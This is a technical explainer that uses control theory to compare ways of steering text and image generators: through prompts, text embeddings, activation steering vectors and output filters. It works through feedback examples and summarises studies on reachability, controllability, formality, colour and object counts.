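# Steering a generative model through its inputs, activations or outputs: a comparison by control theory

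## What does control theory say about choosing where to intervene?

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or video. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most people who work with a trained model cannot change its weights or would rather not, so to change its behaviour they have to intervene while it runs. They can change the input, either by rewording the prompt or by altering its embedding, the list of vectors into which the model converts the words. They can change the activations, the vectors that the network computes at each layer as it processes the input. They can also leave the input and activations alone and act on the output, with a filter that checks the text or image and passes, blocks, replaces or regenerates it.

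Control theory is the engineering study of keeping a system on target. Common examples are thermostats, autopilots and cruise control, and *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) also includes the protocols that route internet traffic. Control theory has been applied to language models recently. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two subjects as converging quickly only since 2023.

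Control theory is useful here mainly because it separates where to apply a correction from whether to measure the result during the run and adjust the correction in response. A correction to the input, the activations or the output can be made with or without this feedback.

### The model as a plant

Engineers call the system under control the plant. For steering, the plant is the generative model with its weights fixed; fine-tuning or editing the weights amounts to building a different plant. A controller chooses an input u, and the plant delivers an output y. Between them lies the state x, the numbers that, together with future inputs, determine what the plant does next. Åström and Murray give the planets as an example: their positions and velocities at one moment suffice to predict their motion, and nobody needs their history. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026),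 in *Physical AI*, writes the general form as

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + ε(t)

The disturbance w is anything other than the controller's actions that pushes the state or output off target, and ε is measurement error. The setpoint r is the target value for the state or output. The error is r − y.

A language model has several time scales, so one step of t can mean different things. On the fastest scale, each step is one layer. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as a chain of functions in which layer k turns the state z(k) into z(k+1). In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that state is a table with one column of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer uses attention to mix information between the columns, then puts each column separately through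 a small network. Both times, it adds the result to what was there before. This matters for steering because a vector inserted at layer 10 stays in the running sum that later layers receive.

After the last layer, the model converts its final column into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text until a special end token appears. Nosrati and colleagues treat each token as one time step and all the text so far as the state. This is an unusual plant by the standards of mechanical engineering because its state grows by one token per step, supplied by either the controller or the model. The output is the last few tokens of the state.

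Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, which is feedback in the broad sense of a cycle. But the cycle doesn't compare the text with a setpoint, so it doesn't keep the text on target, and one badly chosen token early in an answer can pull the rest further away. The cycle is part of the plant, the system being controlled, so a controller has to account for it.

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, whose clock counts denoising steps instead of tokens. A diffusion model starts from random noise in the shape of a picture and applies the same network some tens of times. At each step the network takes the current noisy picture, the step number and the embedding of the prompt, and estimates the noise in the picture. A rule called the sampler removes part of that estimated noise and passes the result to the next step. The state is the half-finished picture,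 usually in compressed form, and the output is the picture after the last step. Video models treat a block of frames in the same way. The layer clock runs inside every denoising step just as it runs inside every token. Later steps have some chance to repair an earlier error because each step reworks the entire picture, whereas ordinary text generation never revises a token once it has written it.

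A conversation also has a slower timescale, measured in turns. Each message and reply becomes part of the context, so the state carries over from one turn to the next, which is why Nosrati and colleagues object to benchmarks that test isolated question-answer pairs. For a developer who has written standing instructions for a chatbot, the user's next message is a disturbance in the control-theory sense, an input that the developer did not choose and that can push the output off target.

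### Feedforward, feedback and the place of the correction

Feedforward (open-loop) control fixes the correction in advance from a model of the plant and does not measure the result. Feedback (closed-loop) control computes the correction from the error measured during the run. Åström and Murray point out that feedback is reactive, since an error must exist before the controller can respond to it. Feedforward can act earlier, but without a good model of the plant, the correction has the wrong size or comes at the wrong time.

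"Feedforward" has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where a "feedforward layer" or "feedforward network" is one in which data move only from the first layer to the last. There the word describes the wiring of the plant, not the method of controlling it.

Open-loop schemes can still contain a sensor. In Åström and Murray's account, feedforward often works by measuring a disturbance before it enters the system. A developer could do this by running a classifier on each incoming question and adding a caution to the prompt whenever the question concerns medicines. The prompt then varies with the question, but the scheme is still open-loop as long as nobody checks whether the answer was cautious.

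Interventions on the activations commonly rely on a steering vector, a direction that someone adds to them. The usual recipe starts from two sets of sentences that differ in one respect, say a hundred polite requests and a hundred rude ones. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = average(polite) − average(rude)

Subtracting the averages roughly cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as their subject matter, and leaves a vector v that points from rude to polite. In a toy case with two dimensions instead of thousands, a polite average of (3, 1) and a rude average of (1, 1) would give v = (2, 0). Accidental differences also remain, so if the polite requests happen to be longer, v partly encodes length. Nosrati and colleagues also describe a method that takes more computation, in which an optimiser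 searches for a vector that makes the model write in the target style. During generation, the researcher replaces the activation a with a + λv, where λ sets the strength of the intervention. The projection of an activation onto the direction of v, called the feature strength, indicates how present the concept is. In the toy case, an activation of (1.5, 4) has a feature strength of 1.5.

Crossing the place of an intervention with the kind of loop gives six cells.

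| Place | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | A program scores each answer and rewrites the prompt in response |
| Activations | The same steering vector at the same strength for every token | A probe measures feature strength, and the controller adds an amount that depends on the shortfall |
| Output | A fixed list of banned tokens, whose probability the decoder sets to zero | A checker scores the finished text or image and orders a new one if the score is too low |

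Common decoding rules such as top-k and top-p sampling belong with the banned tokens. As Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe them, top-k sampling restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both change the output by a fixed rule, with no target for the finished text and no error to correct. The rows also overlap over time, because a token that a filter replaces at one step is part of the input at the next.

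If λ and v are constants, adding λv is open-loop control by the definition above, because the added term doesn't depend on the current activation. Others would fill in the activation row differently. Nosrati and colleagues classify the plain addition of λv as state feedback, and Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, argue that popular steering methods correspond to proportional controllers, the simplest kind of feedback. LiSeCo, which Nosrati and colleagues also cover, measures each activation and adjusts it only when needed. Its designers first train a probe at each layer that converts activations into a score for some attribute, and they choose a permitted range of scores. During generation, the controller leaves an activation alone if its score is within that range, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings it back.

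### What each kind of control gets wrong

A small calculation makes the difference between the two kinds of control concrete. Let y be the politeness of a reply on some scale, let the setpoint be 1, and let u be the strength of an intervention at whichever place. Suppose that the plant settles at

y = g·u + d

The designer believes g = 1 and d = 0. In fact, the model responds more weakly, with g = 0.8, and something in the conversation lowers politeness, with d = −0.3.

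Feedforward sets u = 1 based on the designer's beliefs, which gives y = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50. Proportional feedback sets u = k(1 − y), where the gain k determines how strongly the controller responds to error. With k = 9, y = 7.2(1 − y) − 0.3, so 8.2y = 6.9 and y is about 0.84. Adding the two corrections together brings y closer to the target of 1 than either does alone.

| Controller | Correction u | Output y | Error |
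|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feedback | 9(1 − y) | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Both | 1 + 9(1 − y) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Both, with a sensor that reads 0.2 too high | 1 + 9(1 − (y + 0.2)) | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Feedforward misses the target by the error in the designer's model's prediction of the output. A designer who knew the true values of g and d would have set u = 1.625 and hit the target exactly, without a sensor. With a worse model, the correction can do harm. A designer who believed d was +0.3 would have lowered u to 0.7 and obtained an output of 0.26.

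Feedback alone comes much closer to 1 and requires no knowledge of g or d, but it still falls short. The error that remains after the controller has settled is called the steady-state error. The Physical Intelligence Team explains it with a robot driving up a slope. The robot needs a constant driving force to counter gravity, but a proportional controller produces force only in proportion to the error, so the robot settles at a speed below the setpoint. Integral action, which accumulates the error over time, can remove the remaining error. Adding feedforward also helps because it supplies most of the effort in advance and leaves a smaller gap for feedback to close.

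The last row of the table shows the price. Write e for the error that feedforward would leave by itself and n for the bias of the sensor. The final error is then

(e + g·k·n) / (1 + g·k)

With g·k = 7.2, feedback divides the designer's mistake by 8.2, reducing it from 0.50 to 0.06, but it also passes on 7.2/8.2, or 88%, of the sensor's bias. The fraction of the mistake that remains and the fraction of the bias that is passed on always add up to one. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) sets out this identity for linear systems in general. Raising the gain therefore cannot correct for a biased sensor. As k grows, the output approaches 0.80, which is off by the sensor's full bias of 0.2.

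A sensor that reports errors with the wrong sign is worse still. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, notes that low sensitivity to errors depends on the choice of controller, and that feedback of the wrong sign can make a system more sensitive than it would be with no feedback. In the example, adding feedback with a gain of −0.5 to feedforward lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.17. A probe that has learned to score sarcasm as politeness could have the same effect on a language model.

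Antsaklis nevertheless traces the general preference for feedback to uncertainty about the plant and its surroundings. A driver on a hilly road could work out the right fuel for each incline beforehand only with an exact model of the engine, a map of the slopes and a forecast of the wind. It is easier to watch the speedometer and adjust. Generative models seem to be a strong case for feedback too, because nobody has an exact model of how a given prompt or vector changes the output, and users keep introducing new disturbances. But no instrument measures politeness as directly as a speedometer measures speed. Any sensor for it is another imperfect model, and a high gain makes the output follow that sensor's errors.

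### How the place affects the loop

The calculation assumed that the controller measures and corrects the output at the same time. If it must instead wait for a complete answer before adjusting the next one, feedforward with a gain of 9 produces successive outputs of 0.50, 4.10 and −21.8, with each swing about seven times as large as the one before. The swings die out only if the gain stays below 1.25, and with a gain of 1 the output settles at 0.72. A controller with memory can do better by making only part of the adjustment after each answer (less than a quarter, for a gain of 9), but it cannot repair an answer the user has already received.

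Åström illustrates the same limit with the example of balancing a stick upright. A person, whose nerves take about 0.07 seconds to respond, can reliably balance a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance a 4-centimetre stick. He distinguishes limits that belong to the plant, which only a redesign can change, from limits such as delay, which an engineer can change by moving or adding sensors and actuators.

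The delay in a control loop depends partly on where it intervenes. A loop that rewrites the prompt has to wait for at least part of an answer, often hundreds of tokens, while a check on single tokens waits for one. A controller in the activations can measure at one layer and act at the next, before the model has produced the token. Activations therefore allow the shortest delay, but they tend to give a worse measurement, because feature strength is an internal stand-in for the quality that people care about, while a checker at the output examines the actual text. The Physical Intelligence Team warns that a loop can regulate the wrong variable with high precision, as when a robot hand holds its position perfectly and crushes a fragile object because nobody is monitoring the force. Similarly, a steering loop could hold feature strength at its setpoint while the answers become nonsense.

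Feedforward and feedback can also enter at different places. Åström recommends designing feedforward to obtain the desired response to commands, and feedback to handle disturbances, measurement noise and errors in the model of the plant. A developer might therefore put the standing request in the system prompt and correct the activations, based on measurements, to deal with whatever comes up in the conversation.

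Åström gives an example of a system whose output follows a change of setpoint smoothly but diverges after a small disturbance. A steering method that scores well on the attribute it targets may likewise fail on unfamiliar prompts, so a single success rate is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

Control engineers also judge a scheme by its robustness, disturbance rejection, controllability and observability. Robustness is how well the result holds when the plant differs from the designer's model. If g fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, the output would drop from 0.50 to 0.30 under feedforward, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 under the combination. Disturbance rejection is how little of an outside push reaches the output. With g at 0.8, a further push of −0.2 would lower the output from 0.50 to 0.30 under feedforward, but only from 0.94 to 0.91 under the combination. Controllability is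 whether the available inputs can move the state in every direction, and observability is whether the state can be worked out from the outputs that can be measured. Neither of these last two depends on the controller's design. If a prompt cannot change some feature of the activations, or if no available measurement detects that feature, a higher gain will not help, and the designer has to act or measure somewhere else.

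## How far can a prompt steer a model?

Feedback can bring an output to its setpoint only if some available input leads there, and there may be no prompt that does. In control theory, the reachable set contains the outputs that some allowed input can produce from a given starting state. The controllable set contains the outputs that allowed inputs can produce from every starting state, or nearly every one. For a chatbot, the starting state might be the opening of a conversation, the input the user's next request, and the output the number of words in the reply. Suppose that requests can produce any length from 1 to 10 words after the opening "Hello", but only lengths from 3 to 10 after "Hi". A two-word reply is then reachable from "Hello", but it is outside the controllable set for the two openings, which contains lengths from 3 to 10. Both sets also depend on which inputs are allowed, and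 studies of prompting differ widely on this.

### Reaching a single token

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of reachability in language models. The starting state is a passage of text the controller cannot change, and the control input is a string of at most k tokens placed before it. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the plant is deterministic. An output is reachable if some such string makes the model write it immediately after the passage. The controller may not type the output itself.

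They proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one per token. The prompt's tokens contribute to the average, but so do the tokens of the fixed passage. Let a be the length of the part of the layer's output, computed from the passage alone, that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part, and k tokens cannot do so if

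a > k·γ, where γ = e^α · σ · M / g

Here σ·M is the maximum length of the vector that one prompt token can contribute, where M is the largest allowed size of a token's embedding and σ is the most that the layer can stretch it. Before the layer scales the weights to add up to one, e^α is the largest weight it can give to one prompt token, and g is the total weight of the passage's tokens. If e^α = 2, σ·M = 5, g = 20 and a = 3, then γ = 0.5 and no prompt of five tokens or fewer can produce the desired output. The amount a prompt can cancel grows in proportion to its length. The bound can rule out an output but cannot show that an output is reachable, and it covers one layer, not a whole model.

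Bhargava and colleagues tested what whole models can reach by searching for prompts that made Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b produce a target token after a given passage. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the actual next token as the target. They built prompts of up to three tokens with a greedy search, and prompts of 4 to 10 tokens with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that swaps tokens in the prompt using the model's gradients. For each model, they found a working prompt of at most 10 tokens for more than 97% of the passages.

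The true next token is a fairly easy target because the models were trained to predict it. The search also succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities. On Falcon-7b, success fell to 46% when the researchers drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking. Still, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. These percentages are lower limits, because a working prompt may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

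The search used the model's weights to find a separate string for each passage and target, and the strings didn't have to make sense. A person who wants a moderately formal email has only ordinary words and expects the same request to work in any conversation. Formality is also a property of the whole reply, so controlling the first token isn't enough, although many different replies would be formal enough. Reachability requires only that some input works, but the user also needs to know which one. That is much easier if asking for more formality produces a more formal reply.

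### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, study the user's version of the problem. Their work, mostly done at Apple, treats a conversation as a control process whose clock counts turns. The starting state x(0) is the opening. At each turn the user supplies an input u, the model φ writes a reply x that depends on everything so far, and a measuring function h, which they call the readout map, scores the reply:

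x(t) = φ(x(t−1), …, x(0); u(t−1), …, u(0))

y(t) = h(x(t))

The readout map can be a character count or a neural network that rates formality. The method treats φ as a black box, so it also works for image generators. The input could be a steering vector, although Cheng and colleagues experimented with prompts. A single request is open-loop control, while telling the model the measured error in the next message closes the loop, with a delay of one full reply.

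Prompts and replies consist of whole tokens, which limits the outputs a prompt can reach. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write at most V^n different replies of n tokens, so even a formality score on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 can take only finitely many values. Cheng and colleagues call this the discrete bottleneck. An image generator that starts from fixed noise also has it, because each prompt gives one image. The limit comes from the prompt's discreteness. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that freely chosen embedding vectors could make a transformer produce almost any output, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering vectors almost surely lead to internal states that no prompt produces.

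A model may therefore be unable to produce a reply with a formality of exactly one third, even if a user asks for it. Cheng and colleagues count a value as reached if some reply scores within a tolerance γ of it. For their calculations, they divide the range of scores into N bins of width γ, so a range from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 gives 10 bins.

### Estimating the sets by sampling

Nobody can try every prompt, so the algorithm samples them:

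1. Draw an opening at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Run m dialogues from it, each with a randomly drawn request, and score the reply at turn t.
3. Take every value within γ of a recorded score as the estimated reachable set for that opening.
4. Repeat for k openings and keep only the values that appear in all k sets. These form the estimated controllable set.

Cheng and colleagues prove how large m and k have to be. For m, they ignore any bin that a random request hits with probability below p. Each remaining bin escapes all m dialogues with probability at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one of N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below a failure probability δ_R, the number of dialogues has to satisfy

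m ≥ log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N, since each dialogue hits one bin.

For k, they define the α-controllable set as the bins that at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach. If the reachable sets are accurate, a bin outside this set appears in each of them with probability below 1 − α. It therefore appears in all k with probability below (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues measure the error by the wrongly kept bins, weighted by the share of openings that reach them. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then keeps this error below ε, except with probability δ_C, if

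k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, because the estimate for every opening has to be right as well.

With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.001 per opening, each opening needs 180 dialogues, since log(0.0001)/log(0.95) is 179.6. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ_C = 0.05, the test needs 51 openings, since log(0.005)/log(0.9) is 50.3. The total is 9,180 dialogues, or up to 45,900 replies if each dialogue lasts five turns. The overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.999^51, about 90%. The failure probability per opening has to be tiny because it compounds over the 51 openings. At 0.05 instead of 0.001, the overall confidence would drop to about 7%.

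The theorems assume nothing about the model except that the scores have a limited range, so they require more samples than are typically needed. When Cheng and colleagues compared the reachability formula with 10,000 scored replies from Gemma3-4B, the formula gave 104 samples for 95% confidence, but about 40 were enough. Rare outputs take many samples to cover in any case. Lowering p from 0.05 to 0.001 in the example raises the number of dialogues per opening from 180 to about 9,200, which matters to a developer worried about an output that appears once in a thousand requests.

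The estimated controllable set can also include a value that no one knows how to request. For example, an output that only 1% of random requests produce has an 84% chance of appearing at least once in 180 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues therefore report calibration as well as coverage. Coverage is the share of the range that the controllable set includes. Calibration is how well the result matches the request, and they measure it by correlation and average error.

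### Formality over five turns

In the main text experiment, a simulated user asks for a story with a formality between 0% and 100%, and a separate neural network scores the reply. If the score doesn't match the request, the next message tells the model whether the answer was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and measured levels. Few real users would give such precise feedback. The openings are ordinary conversation starters unrelated to formality. Cheng and colleagues tested three small models. The first request included either no examples or five sample sentences, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality.

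| Model | Full range by turn five, no examples | Full range by turn five, with examples | Wider coverage from examples alone or feedback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | No | No | Feedback |
| Qwen3-4B | No | Yes | Examples |
| Gemma3-4B | No | Yes | Examples |

The last column compares one turn with examples to five turns without them. Examples are a feedforward correction because they give the model information about the scale before it writes anything. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, examples helped more than four rounds of correction. Without examples, the controllable sets grew from turn to turn, but all three models tended to produce formal text.

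Covering the full range from 0 to 1 is a weaker result than it sounds, because with a tolerance of 0.1, replies at just five levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) would be enough. The two successful models differed in calibration. With examples, Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09 by the fifth turn.

The dialogues often overshot the target, even though the user stated both the target and the current level. Overshoot was most visible in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with examples. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65%, and its first sentence scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%. In another, the user asked for 96.31%, and the first reply scored 99.72%. Four rounds of "too formal" brought the score no lower than 99.62%, and the fifth reply repeated the second word for word. Cheng and colleagues observed that Qwen3-4B usually copies the example closest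 to the request and changes a word or two. Near the top of the scale, replacing "at once" with "immediately" barely moves the score, so the feedback had almost no effect.

When Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were prompted without examples, coverage kept increasing with model size, but most of the improvement in calibration occurred among the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a formality at random.

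Success on one task also did not predict success on another. With examples, Gemma3-4B covered 80% of the requested string lengths from 1 to 10 characters. It covered 61% of the range for average word length, against 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which often fell back on stock sentences. Yet Qwen3-4B, unlike Gemma3-4B, was perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but failed the controllability test because its success depended on the opening, a dependence that average accuracy does not show.

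### How far a correction moves the output

A message such as "too formal" gives the model a direction but not a step size. The gain of the loop therefore depends on how the model interprets the user's words. Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *ColorRef* using colours, for which distance is easy to compute. They gave a model the coordinates of a starting colour and asked it to make the colour "a little", "somewhat" or "much" more red. Qwen3-14B typically moved the colour by 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units, respectively.

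If the target is 24 units away, "much more red" typically overshoots it by 52 units, leaving the colour farther off than it started. Any step in the right direction increases the error if it is more than twice the remaining distance. "Somewhat" sounds too weak but is the better choice, because it leaves the colour only 17 units short. Loyola and colleagues therefore measured each model's typical steps on 32 colours, then chose the phrase whose step was closest to the correction needed. On 128 new starting colours, Qwen3-14B's average error after one correction was 6.86 with this method and 12.36 with a fixed rule for choosing phrases. For Gemma 4 12B, the averages were 5.89 and 11.06. Nearly all of the benefit came from the largest corrections. Under the fixed rule, using phrases of different strengths worked no better than asking for "more red".

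In a smaller test that allowed up to five corrections, plain directions brought 148 of 200 colours close enough to the target, calibrated phrases brought 192, and exact numbers brought all 200. Numbers probably work so much better here than in the formality experiment because the model writes the colour coordinates itself, whereas an outside network assigns the formality score. Ordinary words also offer few distinct settings. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model turned ten intensity words into numerical increases. It kept the broad order from weak to strong but gave several words the same number.

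Some of the benefit of a long dialogue could come from extra attempts alone. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested this on translations from English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about timing. Four models received either specific feedback on their errors or only a message that the answer was wrong and they should try again. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with specific feedback, so the content of the message mattered. But in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models that received complete and accurate reports of their errors differed widely in how well they revised, even when they started from the same drafts, and larger models were not consistently better. An error report provides observability, but the model still has to find a change that reduces the error.

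A program can make up for some of this by rejecting bad revisions. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models could write reading passages at five levels of difficulty, measured by the average of four readability formulas. With a single prompt, the models hit the requested level 21% to 32% of the time. Passages at the two easiest levels came out too easy, and those at the other levels came out too hard by about 5 to 12 school grades. In the closed loop, the model proposed edits to an existing passage, and the program kept an edit only if it moved the score towards the target and preserved enough of the names, numbers and keywords. This loop hit the target 92.5% to 98.8% of the time, in fewer than two rounds on average.

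The difference is large enough that the loop probably helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the single prompts produced new passages while the loop started from existing ones. The loop also worked towards the same score used to judge its success. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows control of a readability formula, and nobody tested whether people found the passages easier or harder to read. Their content check would also accept an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

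### Counts, positions and colours in images

For image generators, Cheng and colleagues sent a single prompt with no feedback, so these tests measure open-loop control. In one test, each prompt asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, and an automatic detector counted the result. The test covered 80 kinds of object. FLUX-s did best, with a median correlation above 0.9 between the requested and detected counts, but its median error was 3.52 objects. Results varied considerably between kinds of object.

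Location was harder to control. The prompt asked for an object in the centre or one of the four corners, but the models placed it most often in the centre, less often in the bottom corners and least often in the top ones. FLUX-s could place the object in all five positions, but often not in the one requested.

Saturation, the intensity of an image's colours, shows why coverage is not enough without calibration. Cheng and colleagues describe saturation as not controllable in their main text, but their detailed results show that FLUX-s and SDXL covered the full range. The correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so although these models could produce both dull and vivid images, the requested percentage had almost no influence on which one the user got.

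Newer image models still have trouble with counting. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two methods designed for counting. All became much less accurate as the requested number rose, and all were weak above 50 objects. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), the model FLUX.2 [klein] loosely followed requests for up to 25 objects but failed at 30.

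Those tests also showed that the sensor can miss many objects. When FLUX.2 [klein] was asked for 20, 25 and 30 objects, people counted medians of 19, 20 and 9 in a sample of its images, while the automatic detectors' medians were between 1 and 6. Researchers who rely on such a detector can wrongly conclude that the generator left out objects that the detector missed. Cheng and colleagues requested at most 20 objects, so this problem would mainly affect the upper part of their range.

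### What the guarantees leave out

The confidence levels in *GenCtrl* apply to one combination of requests, openings and readout map, so changing any of these requires a new test. For example, the requests and corrections tested on SmolLM3-3B did not cover the formality range, but another wording might. The search by Bhargava and colleagues shows how much a carefully chosen string can change a model's output. Similarly, Qwen3-4B succeeded with neutral openings but may not succeed in a conversation that begins with a user insisting on slang.

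A guarantee about a formality score does not extend to formality as readers judge it. If the scoring network rates sentences as formal because they are long, the test will measure control over sentence length.

The guarantees also require many more dialogues when a user cares about several attributes at once. Three attributes with ten levels each give up to 1,000 combinations. Even if random requests hit every combination equally often, the formula would require about 13,800 dialogues per opening instead of 180. Cheng and colleagues point out that the real number of combinations is often smaller because attributes vary together. Fewer dialogues are then needed, but a user who wants an unusual combination may not be able to get it. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when asked to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, changed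 the formality too. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects.

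## What does editing the text embedding add to editing the words?

Rewording a request changes the result in jumps, as the colour experiments of Loyola and colleagues showed. An embedding consists of real numbers, so a program can move it by any amount and can reach points that match no possible wording.

"Text embedding" has two slightly different meanings. In an image or video generator, the embedding comes from a text encoder, a separate network that reads the prompt and produces one vector per token. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so its vector for "man" also depends on the rest of the sentence. In a language model, the embedding is each token's fixed vector from a table, before any mixing.

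### Building a slider from pairs of prompts

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) turns a concept such as "smile" into a slider without training any part of the generator:

1. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A portrait of a sad person" and "A portrait of a happy person".
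2. The text encoder processes each prompt. The program keeps only the vectors for the words that express the concept, here "sad" and "happy", and averages them if a word or phrase has several tokens.
3. As with any steering vector, the program subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. It then scales the difference to length 1, which gives the direction d.
4. For a new prompt p, a second language model chooses which tokens to edit.
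5. The program adds the direction to the vectors of those tokens, and the generator makes the image from the edited embedding:

E(p)′ = E(p) + α·d

The strength α can take any value. The first three steps take a little over a minute and are needed only once per concept.

The choice of which tokens to edit matters because the generator uses the vectors of all the tokens. When the edit is a smile, the second language model selects "man" in "a portrait of a man", but "sad" in "a portrait of a sad man". On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, editing only the first token of the prompt barely changed the image. Editing every token had a slightly stronger effect than editing the selected ones, but moved the image much further from the original (0.34 against 0.20 on DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look).

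### When one direction changes two things

Ekin and Gandelsman illustrate the problem of accidental differences with a direction for age built from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Moving along this direction makes the person more masculine as well as older.

Suppose an embedding had just two coordinates, age and masculinity. Pairs that mention only a "person" might average (1, 0) for old and (−1, 0) for young, so their difference, (2, 0), changes only age. If half of the pairs contrast an old man at (1, 1) with a young woman at (−1, −1), the averages become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The difference is now (2, 1), so adding it raises masculinity by one unit for every two units of age. Adjusting α scales both changes by the same factor, so no value of α changes age alone.

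To change age without also changing gender, Ekin and Gandelsman tell the language model to write neutral, balanced pairs, and they average only the vectors for "young" and "old". Averaging only those vectors probably wouldn't be enough, because the encoder mixes some of "man" into its vector for "old". Their example images show age changing with much less change in gender, but they didn't measure how much gender still changed.

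### Finding the usable range

If α is too small, the image doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the image changes in unwanted ways or becomes incoherent. The right values differ between concepts and prompts, so Ekin and Gandelsman find them with a procedure they call elastic range search.

The search starts with a few evenly spaced strengths, from zero up to a maximum estimated from the contrasting prompts. It generates an image at each strength and measures the DreamSim distance between neighbours. Suppose the strengths are 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the distances between neighbouring images are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.05. Most of the change happens between 10 and 20, so the search adds a strength at 15. It also shifts existing strengths towards the neighbour whose image differs more, which evens out the visual steps. When the strengths stop shifting, it discards those whose images differ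 too little or too much from the unedited one. For local edits such as a smile on FLUX.1-dev, it keeps distances between 0.05 and 0.15. For changes of style or scene, the range is 0.15 to 0.30.

In control terms, the search is a feedback loop that runs before the final image is made. It generates images, measures the change, compares it with a target and adjusts α. α is then fixed, so making the final image is feedforward control. The loop is slow, at about 14 images and 26 seconds per prompt, but the user doesn't see the failed attempts.

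However, the search has a serious gap because its sensor, DreamSim, measures how much an image has changed, not whether the person is smiling more. The biased age direction could easily pass the search, because a change of gender also counts as visual change. The search also cannot extend what the generator can draw. Ekin and Gandelsman's generator drew five fingers even when prompted for six, so the direction between the two prompts could not produce a six-fingered hand. For video, they showed examples from Wan2.1 but could not run the search, because they knew of no sufficiently good measure of visual difference between videos.

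### How it compares with other sliders

Ekin and Gandelsman compared their method with five others on 198 prompts. Three of the five are for FLUX.1-dev. Flux Slider trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, SAEdit trains a network to find directions in the text embedding, and FluxSpace changes the generator's activations without training. The other two, SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext, are trained add-ons for FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits existing images.

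| Method | Needs training | Model | Edit success | MID | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding edit | No | FLUX.1-dev | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Flux Slider | Yes | FLUX.1-dev | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| SAEdit | Yes | FLUX.1-dev | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| FluxSpace | No | FLUX.1-dev | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Embedding edit | No | Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| SliderEdit | Yes | FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
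| Kontinuous Kontext | Yes | FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

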